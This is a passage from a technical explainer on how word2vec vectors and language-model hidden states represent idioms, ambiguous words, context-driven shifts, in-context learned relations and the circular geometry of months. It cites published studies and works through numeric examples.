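Both models did worse on literal uses in the languages whose idioms they had learned best. This may be because a well-known figurative meaning is hard to override, although the groups of languages also differ in other ways. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since asking what the phrase means could prompt a model to give the idiom's dictionary meaning whatever the context. Across all nine models, accuracy was about five percentage points higher when the idiom appeared in a conversation instead of a single sentence.

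Recognizing an idiom's meaning in a multiple-choice test is also easier than giving the idiom a vector close to those of other phrases with the same meaning. *IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 embedding models on 107 English idioms. Given a passage that used "break the ice" figuratively, a model had to find passages with the same meaning, including ones that used a phrase such as "ease the tension" instead. It had to rank these above passages about breaking actual ice. Even the strongest models struggled and relied heavily on shared words and topics.

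## Words with several meanings, such as bank

"Bank" can mean a business that lends money or the side of a river, but word2vec has only one vector for both. During training, sentences about money move this vector towards those of words such as "loan" and "credit", while sentences about rivers move it towards "shore" and "water", so it ends up somewhere between the two groups.

When a word with several meanings has a single vector, the vector's nearest neighbours can omit one of the meanings or mix several. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015) trained skip-gram on Wikipedia in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*. The words closest to "plant" were "plants", "flowering", "weed", "fungus" and "biomass", none of which relate to factories. The words closest to "apple" were "blackberry", "macintosh", "acorn", "pear" and "plum". This second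 list mixes fruit with computers, and BlackBerry and Acorn are also technology companies.

An ambiguous word also distorts the distances between other words. The distance from "pollen" to "refinery" can't be greater than the distance from "pollen" to "plant" plus the distance from "plant" to "refinery". If "plant" is close to both, these two unrelated words have to be fairly close to each other.

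### A weighted sum of meanings

The compromise has a simple form, as Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed. Suppose someone labelled every "bank" in the training text as "bank₁" (money) or "bank₂" (river), and the program then learned a separate vector for each. If the two meanings occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, the ordinary vector should be close to

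$$v_{\text{bank}}\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{bank}_1}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{bank}_2}$$

For example, let the first of two coordinates stand for money and the second for water, with $v_{\text{bank}_1}=(5,0)$ and $v_{\text{bank}_2}=(0,5)$. If 80% of the occurrences are about money, then

$$v_{\text{bank}}\approx0.8\,(5,0)+0.2\,(0,5)=(4,1)$$

This vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the money meaning and 0.24 with the river meaning. The rarer meaning is still present, but a list of nearest neighbours would probably not show it.

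Arora and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model of text. Each short stretch of text has a topic vector, and a word is more likely to occur if its own vector has a large dot product with the topic vector. To calculate a word's vector in this model, one averages the vectors of the words in each window around it, averages the results over all its occurrences, and multiplies by a matrix that is the same for every word. If 80% of the windows around "bank" are about money and 20% are about rivers, the overall average is 0.8 times the average for money plus 0.2 times the average for rivers. Multiplying by a matrix preserves this sum, so the vector for "bank" is the same weighted sum of the vectors its two meanings would have as separate words.

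Real text doesn't follow the model exactly, so the researchers tested the formula on artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout the text. They used the two words' original vectors as the vectors of the new word's two meanings. With ten such pairs, the GloVe vectors of the new words had an average cosine of 0.91 with the vectors the formula predicted. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. For word2vec, the cosines were between 0.86 and 0.92.

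The meanings of real words were not labelled throughout the text, so the researchers estimated a vector for each meaning from its definition and example sentences in WordNet. They then measured how closely a weighted sum of these vectors could match the word's skip-gram vector. The average cosine was 0.73. It would be about 0.1 for a random vector in 300 dimensions and the best-matching weighted sum of three other random vectors.

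### Recovering the meanings

The vector (4, 1) alone doesn't determine which vectors were combined to produce it, because it equals both $0.8\,(5,0)+0.2\,(0,5)$ and $0.5\,(6,0)+0.5\,(2,2)$. The vectors of other words help to choose between such sums. If the vectors for "loan" and "credit" point in one direction and those for "shore" and "coast" in another, those two directions are good candidates for the meanings of "bank".

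Sparse coding applies this idea to the whole vocabulary. It looks for a set of directions $A_1,\dots,A_m$ such that every word's vector is approximately the sum of a few of them:

$$v_w\approx\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j,\qquad\text{with at most five of the }\alpha_{w,j}\text{ different from zero}$$

Arora and colleagues got the best results with about 2,000 directions. There are far fewer directions than words, so many words share each direction, and most directions correspond to a recognizable topic. The table lists some of the words closest to the five directions for "tie" and the five for "spring".

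| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowering, fragrant |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The last one or two directions for a word are often mistakes, such as opera for "tie". The method is also coarse, since WordNet lists far more than 2,000 meanings. In another test, the researchers mixed an ambiguous word's true meanings with meanings of other words to make a list of 20, and described each meaning by eight related words. The program used both the directions and the word vectors to choose four meanings from the list. It found 75% of the true ones, and 65% of its choices were correct. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about equally well.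 Researchers now apply a related method, the sparse autoencoder, to the hidden states of language models.

### Several vectors per word

A more direct solution is to store a vector for each meaning. Huang, Socher and colleagues did this before word2vec existed, in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes* (2012). For each occurrence of a word, they averaged the vectors of the five words on either side, giving less weight to common words. They sorted these averages into ten clusters, labelled each occurrence with its cluster, and trained a vector for each label. One vector for "bank" was close to "corporation", "insurance" and "company", and another to "shore", "coast" and "direction".

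They also collected people's similarity ratings for 2,003 pairs of words, with each word shown in a sentence. The correlation between the model's similarities and the ratings rose from 0.586 with one vector per word to 0.657 with ten. But according to Neelakantan and colleagues, the method took a week to learn several vectors for each of 6,000 words.

Neelakantan and colleagues adapted skip-gram to learn a word's different meanings during training. Each word has several vectors, and the program stores the average context in which it has used each one. Each time the word occurs, the program finds the stored average most similar to the current context and updates only the matching vector. In one version every word has three vectors, and in another the program adds a vector when the context is unlike all the stored averages. Training 300-number vectors took five to six hours, compared with an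 hour and a half for ordinary skip-gram.

The second version learned four vectors for "plant". One was close to factories and another to power stations, but two were botanical, so the clusters don't always match the meanings in a dictionary. On the ratings that Huang and colleagues had collected, the results depended on how the vectors were used:

| Vectors of 300 numbers | Correlation with ratings |
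|---|---|
| Skip-gram, one vector per word | 0.652 |
| Three per word, weighted by how well each fits the sentence | 0.693 |
| Three per word, using only the one that fits best | 0.573 |

Choosing a single meaning for a word gave worse results than using one vector that mixes all its meanings. The mixed vector always contains some of the right meaning, which a wrong choice discards.

Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, tested whether giving a word a separate vector for each meaning helps with practical tasks. Accuracy in labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on rose from 92.5% with one vector of 50 numbers per word to 93.8% with multi-sense vectors of the same length. But doubling the length of the ordinary vectors gave 94.0%. Separate vectors made no significant difference in judging whether a text is positive or negative, perhaps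 because words such as "good" and "bad" have much the same tone in all their meanings.

Using a separate vector for each meaning of a word improved estimates of how closely two sentences are related when a simple network processed the sentences. The improvement was no longer significant with an LSTM, a more advanced network that can control which information it keeps. Li and Jurafsky suspected that such a network can extract the information it needs from a single vector that mixes the meanings.

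*EDS-MEMBED* (2021) points out that multi-sense vectors also need more training text, because a word's occurrences are divided among its vectors. It is often unclear how many vectors a word should have. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) gives the example of "blood bank", where "bank" could have its financial meaning or a separate one.

### How attention separates the meanings

A language model also starts with a single vector for "bank", its token embedding, but attention then changes it. The following example uses a single attention head and the two-token texts "river bank" and "loan bank". The first coordinate again stands for money and the second for water. The token embeddings are (4, 1) for "bank", (0, 4) for "river" and (4, 0) for "loan". To keep the arithmetic short, each token's value equals its embedding, queries and keys are single numbers, and there is no feed-forward part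 or rescaling.

Suppose the query of "bank" is 2, the keys of "river" and "loan" are 1, and the key of "bank" is 0. The earlier word then gets a score of $2\times1=2$, and "bank" itself gets $2\times0=0$. The softmax turns these scores into weights:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^0}\approx0.88,\qquad\frac{e^0}{e^2+e^0}\approx0.12$$

After "river", the attention output is $0.88\,(0,4)+0.12\,(4,1)\approx(0.5,3.6)$. Adding this to the original vector gives (4.5, 4.6). After "loan", the output is about (4.0, 0.1), which gives (8.0, 1.1).

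A second layer with the same settings repeats the process. By then the first word's vector has doubled, because that word can attend only to itself.

| Vector at "bank" | After "river" | After "loan" | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 1 |
| After one layer | (4.5, 4.6) | (8.0, 1.1) | 0.79 |
| After two layers | (5.0, 12.2) | (16.0, 1.3) | 0.45 |

The first layer makes the river meaning about as strong as the money meaning, and the second makes it dominant. The network can shift the vector by any amount, so "blood bank" can have its own position, whereas a multi-sense model chooses from a list of meanings. A real model has thousands of coordinates, none labelled "money", and many attention heads and feed-forward parts contribute to the shift.

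### ELMo and BERT

*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced ELMo, which used LSTMs rather than attention to give each occurrence of a word its own vector. The paper gave evidence that these vectors separate meanings. For individual occurrences of "play", it found that the nearest neighbours came from sentences that used the word with the same meaning and as the same part of speech.

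The researchers also used SemCor, a collection of texts in which people had marked each word's WordNet meaning. They averaged ELMo's vectors over all occurrences of each meaning, then assigned each new occurrence the meaning whose average was nearest to its vector. This again represents a word by several vectors, but people supplied the list of meanings, and the vectors being averaged already depended on the sentence around the word.

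BEM, a 2020 system based on BERT, compares words with definitions. One network computes a hidden state for the word in its sentence, another computes a vector for each definition, and the system chooses the definition whose vector has the highest dot product with the hidden state. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores on a standard set of English texts. BEM got 79.0%, compared with 65.2% for always choosing a word's most frequent meaning. ConSeC, a 2021 system, got 83.2%.

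Philippov and colleagues also tested where a BERT-based system of the same type holds information about an ambiguous word's meaning. When they replaced the hidden state at that word with a single vector for the whole sentence, accuracy fell by nine percentage points, so the hidden state at the word provides information that is harder to obtain from the sentence vector.

*WiC* (2018) introduced Word-in-Context, a test that needs no list of meanings. Each question has two sentences that contain the same noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "stream" has different meanings in "Stream of consciousness" and "Two streams of development run through American history". According to *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019), the test leaves out pairs of WordNet meanings that are very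 similar. The answer is "yes" for half of the sentence pairs, so guessing scores 50%. A word2vec vector by itself can't do better, because it is the same in both sentences.

One way to take the Word-in-Context (WiC) test with contextual vectors is to find the stored meaning nearest to each of the word's two occurrences and check whether the two meanings match (*LMMS Reloaded*, 2021). GPT-style models usually answer a written question instead. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-3 (2020) and Chinchilla (2022) scored close to chance this way.

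### Clues that come after the word

A GPT-style model, unlike ELMo and BERT, can't use later words, so word order matters more. The hidden state at "bank" can reflect "river" in "the river bank", but not in "the bank of the river", where it is the same as in "the bank of England".

The model can still understand the phrase. When it reaches "river", attention can bring in information from "bank", and the hidden state at "river" or a later token can represent a riverbank. The model predicts the next word from that later position, so it doesn't need to correct the state at "bank". Idioms such as "kick the bucket" work similarly. The limit matters mainly to researchers who take the hidden state at "bank" as the model's representation of the word.

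Averaging a language model's hidden states to get one vector for a whole text can make different texts seem more alike than they are. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The hidden states for "She loves summer" are identical in both sentences because the model computes them without using the words that follow.

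To fix this, they give the model the text twice, with an instruction such as "rewrite the sentence", and use only the hidden states from the second copy. Every position in the second copy can attend to all of the first. If the text is "the bank of the river", the second "bank" can attend to the first "river".

To check that this works, Springer and colleagues used groups of three sentences with the same first half: an original, one whose second half paraphrased the original's, and one whose second half had a different meaning. They gave Mistral-7B each sentence twice and averaged its hidden states over only the first half of the second copy. The original's average was usually closer to the paraphrase's than to the other sentence's, so the hidden states for the first half did contain information from the second half. The experiment did not test single ambiguous words.

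On a large benchmark for text vectors, repeating the text raised Mistral-7B's score by nearly ten points without further training. After fine-tuning for the task, the gain was only about 0.7 points. Because the last token can attend to the whole text, its hidden state can also be used after a single reading, which takes less computation. But without fine-tuning, adding even one random token to the end of each sentence lowered this method's accuracy.

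Repetition doubles the length of the input, but other methods avoid this. Springer and colleagues mention a model that was fine-tuned on high-quality synthetic text and reached the best scores at the time while processing the input only once. LLM2Vec (2024) lets every position in a GPT-style model attend to the whole text, as in BERT, and then trains the model further so that it can use the later words.

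### Related and unrelated meanings

The two meanings of "bank" are unrelated in present-day English, so linguists call it a homonym. "Newspaper" has related meanings, since it can refer to a printed paper or the company that publishes it. This is called polysemy, and it often follows a pattern. "School", for example, can mean a building or an institution. A single sentence can use both meanings, as in "The school has a leaking roof and a new head teacher", but using both meanings of "bank" this way would sound odd.

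*Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) compared people's ratings of how similar two uses of a word are with the cosine between the ELMo or BERT vectors for those uses. People rated related meanings as less similar than identical ones but more similar than unrelated ones. The larger version of BERT matched their ratings best. Its vectors clearly separated homonyms and some kinds of related meanings, but consistently failed to separate other kinds of related meanings.

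For recent GPT-style models, there is more evidence from their answers than from their hidden states. Philippov and colleagues discuss the test sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." Here "study" could mean an activity or the document that describes it. The next sentence refers to "the report", which suggests the document. The original label was the activity, but three lexicographers and three leading language models all chose the document. The hidden state at "study" can't have contained the clue from the later sentence, but the models could still use it because they answered after reading both sentences.

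### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, general-purpose language models had caught up with specialized systems at choosing a word's meaning from a list. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues in which GPT-4o scored 83.2% and the specialized system ConSeC scored 83.0%. On a sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5% and a human expert scored 91.25%. *Inspicio* (2026) summarizes several such studies, in which larger models did better but even the best were unreliable on rare or subtly different meanings.

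Some of the remaining errors came from mistakes in the answer key. Philippov and colleagues, most of whom work for a company building a dictionary for language learners, had three lexicographers review 363 answers in the key that versions of GPT-5.5 disputed. They corrected 211 answers and removed 56 items. The table shows scores on the corrected test, first with WordNet's fine distinctions and then with similar meanings merged.

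| System | WordNet meanings | Merged meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| ConSeC | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| Most frequent meaning | 61.6% | 76.6% |

With the original labels, GPT-5.5 had scored only 85.4%. Using GPT-5.5 to choose which items to review could have favoured that model, but Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained almost as much from the corrections. The options were listed with the most frequent meaning first, but putting them in random order lowered the average score of five models by only 0.23 percentage points, so the models were not just picking the first option.

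Most of the leading models' remaining errors therefore involve closely related meanings, which experts also find hard to tell apart. All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet meaning for only 35.5% of the disputed items, but they agreed on 63.1% when similar meanings were merged. The merged list was the company's own, but public alternatives also raised agreement.

These fine distinctions also help explain the poor early results on Word-in-Context, where the model isn't told how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, both with and without a list of the word's possible meanings.

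| Task | Llama 3 70B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or not, broad meanings, no list | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Same meaning or not, broad meanings, with list | 93.9% | 81.0% |
| Same meaning or not, WordNet meanings, no list | 75.1% | 67.7% |
| Same meaning or not, WordNet meanings, with list | 80.4% | 71.9% |
| Choose the meaning from a list, broad meanings | 96.6% | 86.3% |

The list improved the average score in every setting, although it also gives the model extra information. Asking for an explanation before the answer raised the average for broad meanings but slightly lowered it for WordNet meanings, perhaps because explaining draws attention to small differences. In one example, both sentences used "club" for an organized group, but the model answered that the meanings differed because one was a social or sports club and the other a body that made administrative decisions.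 People who reviewed the errors found that many came from such differences over where one meaning ends and another begins, or from debatable labels.

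## How the same word shifts from one sentence to another

"Dog" means the same kind of animal in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". A language model still computes a different hidden state for it in each sentence, because attention acts on unambiguous words too. The hidden states for "dog" might all lie close to one point, like a word2vec vector with small variations, or they might be too spread out for a single vector to represent.

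### ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector varies between sentences in three early models. Its measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. For word2vec, self-similarity would always be 1.

Raw cosines are misleading here because the hidden states of all words tend to point in similar directions. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6, and in the last layer it was almost 1. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" would be low if unrelated words averaged 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random words from the raw cosines.

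After this adjustment, self-similarity was lower in the higher layers of all three models, and close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Some of the words that varied most were "the", "of" and "to", which are hardly ambiguous, so the variety of sentences a word appears in seems to matter more than its number of meanings. Context made the words of a sentence more alike in the higher layers of ELMo, but in GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words.

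Ethayarajh also estimated how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's vectors. On average, the first principal component of a word's vectors accounted for less than 5% of their variation, again after an adjustment for random words. Ethayarajh concluded that a fixed vector would be a poor replacement, and that the models don't simply choose from a short list of meanings.

A word's vectors can vary in many directions and still lie close together. Suppose "dog" has the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) in four sentences. All four have a cosine above 0.99 with their average, (10, 0), yet no single direction accounts for more than half of the variation around that average. With hundreds of dimensions, the largest share for any one direction can be a few percent.

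Fixed vectors extracted from BERT worked fairly well. Ethayarajh used the first principal component of each word's vectors as its fixed vector. The fixed vectors from BERT's first layer had a correlation of 0.32 with one set of similarity ratings, compared with 0.19 for GloVe, and got 24% of the Google analogies right, compared with 19% for GloVe. Those from GPT-2's last layer got only 2% right. GloVe scored much higher on these analogies in other studies, so the figures are useful only for comparing the vectors with each other.

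Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, give more recent evidence that the clouds are compact. They recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-8B for nouns from Wikipedia, each with at least three sentences of preceding text. In the early and middle layers, nearly all the nearest neighbours of an occurrence were other occurrences of the same noun. In the last layers, that share fell to between 20% and 40% when the sample contained many different nouns. This fits the tendency of the highest layers to represent the next token instead of the current one.

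In a comparison of 25 nouns with 25 prepositions, using 400 occurrences of each word, the hidden states of a preposition varied in more independent ways than those of a noun. Similarly, "of" and "to" varied most in the older models.

### A cloud of points and a displacement

The most detailed study of how context moves unambiguous words is *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, by Hu, Niu and Varma. In their picture of a concept as a cloud of hidden states, the effect of a context $c$ on a word $w$ is a displacement from the word's hidden state in a neutral context $c_0$:

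$$d(w,c)=h(w,c)-h(w,c_0)$$

For example, if "river" has the hidden state (3, 1) after a neutral prompt and (4, 3) after a prompt about feelings, its displacement is (1, 2). If the second prompt had the same effect on every word, "carpet" would also move by (1, 2).

Hu and colleagues studied 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. To study the clouds, the researchers took 40 concepts, from "belief" to "carpet", in 100 Wikipedia passages each. To study displacements, they needed many words in the same contexts, so they put each of about 1,000 words into six prompts.

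The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. The other five focused on the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings and associations, or general knowledge. For example, the category prompt for "carpet" was "Thinking of the conceptual category of carpet." The word came near the end so that its hidden state could reflect the instruction.

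The researchers also recorded each word's concreteness, as rated by people, and its density, which is the average cosine between its word2vec vector and those of other words. A word in a dense neighbourhood has many words with similar vectors. The researchers chose the vocabulary so that concreteness and density were almost uncorrelated.

### How far words move, and in which direction

In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, the first principal component of the displacements accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variation. A prompt therefore moves different words in different directions, not just by different amounts.

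This figure leaves out the movement that all words share, because principal components describe variation around the average. Hu and colleagues also measured the angle between each word's displacement and the average direction. The mean squared angle was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, whereas random directions would give about 90 degrees. At these angles, the average direction accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of a displacement's squared length. Each prompt therefore had a substantial effect common to all words, plus an effect specific to each word.

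The table shows the correlations between the words' properties and their displacements, as ranges over the four models and three depths in the network. The distance is relative to the length of the word's neutral hidden state.

| Property of the word | Correlation with distance moved | Correlation with angle from the average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −0.13 to 0.22 | −0.41 to −0.21 |
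| Density | −0.32 to −0.22 | −0.23 to −0.10 |

Concrete words moved in directions closer to the average, and words in dense neighbourhoods moved less. Hu and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts are more flexible because they lack a firm basis in perception.

The correlations are consistent but modest. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the differences in ranking between words, and one of −0.41 for about 17%. The angle also compares a word with other words under the same prompt, so a small angle means that "carpet" moved much as other words did, not necessarily that it varied little from one prompt to another.

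A further limitation is that the study measured displacements with prompts people seldom write, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of carpet". It used natural passages only for the clouds. The words and the concreteness ratings were all English. Displacements in ordinary sentences, or in other languages, might follow different patterns.

Evidence that context affects each word differently also comes from grammar. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split a word's average hidden state in one grammatical class, such as "walk" as a verb, into four parts:

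$$M_{\text{walk, verb}}=\mu+\alpha_{\text{walk}}+\beta_{\text{verb}}+\gamma_{\text{walk, verb}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes, $\alpha$ is specific to "walk" in either class, and $\beta$ is common to all verbs. The remainder, $\gamma$, is specific to "walk" as a verb, and would be zero for every word if the class always added the same vector. In all six pretrained transformers tested, $\gamma$ was present and grew across the layers.

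Such a remainder can appear even when nothing in the language causes it. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class simply added together. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still developed a small $\gamma$. It was detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some of the word-specific movement in language models could be a by-product of how the models compute, too.

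### Agreement between models

If the displacements were mostly noise, they would differ from one model to the next. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether displacements in one model help to predict those in another. They set aside a fifth of the words and used Qwen2.5-7B to find which of the remaining words moved most like each set-aside word. They then predicted the set-aside word's displacement in the other model by averaging the displacements of those similar words in that model, giving more weight to the words that had moved most similarly in Qwen.

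Suppose that in Qwen the displacement of "river" has a cosine of 0.8 with that of "lake" and 0.2 with that of "law". If "lake" moves by (2, 1) in Llama and "law" by (0, 3), the prediction for "river" in Llama is

$$\frac{0.8\,(2,1)+0.2\,(0,3)}{0.8+0.2}=(1.6,\,1.4)$$

The method predicted how far words moved and in which direction they departed from the average. It worked for Llama3.1-8B, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B, while predictions with shuffled weights were no better than chance. The models therefore share part of the word-specific pattern, as well as the general effect of each prompt.

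The researchers also compared models by representational similarity, which measures how closely two models match in which words they place near each other. The displacements in more capable models tended to be more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the study. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Its correlation with model size was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. The researchers note that more capable models may also have had better training data, so capability itself may not be the cause.

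A further test checked whether the models agree merely because they have all learned the same co-occurrence statistics as word2vec and GloVe. For about 300 words, language models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with word2vec or GloVe. They also agreed more than in a control that randomly reassigned the words among the prompts. This difference grew in the deeper layers. A randomly chosen score from the comparisons with real contexts is higher than a randomly chosen score from any of the control conditions more than 91% of the time.

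Hu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence alone can't explain the agreement. The control with reassigned words supports the narrower claim that context matters. The comparison with word2vec is harder to interpret because language models also resemble each other in architecture and training data. Word2vec records only pairs of nearby words, so longer patterns of co-occurrence could still explain the agreement. Agreement with word2vec and GloVe was highest for words in dense neighbourhoods.

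### Concepts as stable directions

Many methods for interpreting or controlling language models assume, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the hidden states. Hu and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this view but also call a single direction a useful approximation. The angles they measured support both statements. Adding one fixed vector to the hidden states could reproduce the part of a prompt's effect that is shared across words, but not the part that differs from word to word.

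A direction can also give different results as a conversation develops. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They found a direction that separated the hidden states of true answers from those of false ones. Some of their example prompts told the model to answer with the opposite of the truth, so the direction did not just indicate which answer the model would give.

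They then replayed a conversation in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness. The direction still separated true and false answers to general questions. But for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the true and false answers swapped sides. A conversation about chakras, in which the model appeared to claim to be a god, had the same effect. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt made clear that it was a story.

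The general questions kept their places, so the direction itself was fairly stable, but the conversation changed where particular statements lay along it. A concept can therefore move while the direction stays fixed, and a researcher can't assume that a statement will stay on the same side of the direction in every context.

### Familiar words with new relations

A prompt can also give words relations that they don't have in the training text. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They produced a long list of words by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour, then gave Llama-3.1-8B the list without the grid.

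The researchers averaged each word's recent hidden states and plotted the averages on two principal components. As the list grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. To measure this without relying on a plot, they added up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}|h_i-h_j|^2$$

This quantity reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. In another experiment, with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to fit the new relations and this allows it to do the task.

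*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) proposes a simpler explanation based on two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each word to the next. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, without a map of the grid.

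Removing these heads did far more damage than removing others. Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words.

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |

Removing the induction heads left the grid intact, but removing the previous-token heads destroyed it, which suggests that the grid comes from mixing each word's vector with that of the word before it. To see how this could work, suppose three words, A, B and C, stand in a row and have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors turns A into (1, 1, 0), B into (0.5, 1, 0.5) and C into (0, 1, 1). The cosine is now 0.87 between neighbours and 0.5 between A and C, so B lies between the other two. The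 same operation on 16 random vectors produced a clear grid. This mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, however, since previous-token heads work from the start.

Copying exact word pairs can't be the whole explanation either. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned four words to each position on a grid and left some pairs of neighbouring words out of the prompt. Gemma 2 still gave these omitted neighbours higher scores than words from non-adjacent positions, although the difference was smaller than for pairs that appeared in the prompt. The four words at each position were similar in meaning, so the model might have copied from similar words instead of inferring the grid.

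### When the new order conflicts with the old one

The days of the week normally form a ring in a language model's hidden states. When Park and colleagues arranged them in a different ring, the usual order remained in the first two principal components and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict according to the new order.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, found a stronger effect by stating a new order explicitly. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, they compared distances between the weekdays' hidden states with distances in the new order and in the usual one. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the usual one. The hidden states also matched the new order better when the prompt only mentioned a weekday without asking about its place in the order.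 At the weekday's own token, however, they still followed the usual order, which may partly explain the difference from Park and colleagues' result. Model size also mattered, as the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B hardly reflected the new order.

A prompt could even change the type of arrangement. When a prompt described the weekdays as a family tree, with some days as parents of others, the days' hidden states separated by level in the tree and no longer formed a ring.

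To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin replaced the hidden state of the weekday in a question with that of another weekday. In the Gemma model, the answer always became the day after the substituted one, in whichever order the prompt set. The model therefore applies the new order to the weekday that the hidden state represents. But David and Fomin acknowledge that the test doesn't show that the ring shape itself produces the answer.

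A model can also represent new relations without being able to use them for another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reproduced the grid effect in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. After the list of words, they gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it in the grid. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These failures would make sense if the grid in the hidden states is a by-product of mixing neighbouring words.

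These effects don't occur in word2vec because its vectors are fixed after training. Someone could train it further on the list of words from the grid, but that would change the vector for "apple" in every later text, including recipes. Someone could also mix the fixed vectors of neighbouring words, as in the example with A, B and C. Each occurrence would then have its own vector, but a person would have to decide which words to mix and in what proportions. In a language model, attention computes those proportions from the text.

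## Months, places and kinds of animal

The months form a circle, with December next to January, in both word vectors and the hidden states of language models. In both, historical years form a curved line and US states form a rough map. These shapes are the strongest evidence that word2vec and language models organize some concepts in the same way.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the shapes from word counts. They filled in $M^*$, the table of word associations in the 2025 theory of word2vec, for the 25,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. They then computed word vectors from the table. For comparison, they gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the hidden states at the last token.

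### Why the months form a circle

In Wikipedia, how strongly two months are associated depends mainly on the time between them. March is associated with April about as strongly as October is with November, and the association weakens as the gap grows. Each row in the part of $M^*$ that covers the months is therefore roughly the row above it, shifted by one place.

A table like this has wave-shaped eigenvectors. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and give month $m$ the value $\cos(30°m)$. The months $r$ places after it and $r$ places before it then have values that add up to

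$$\cos(30°(m+r))+\cos(30°(m-r))=2\cos(30°r)\,\cos(30°m)$$

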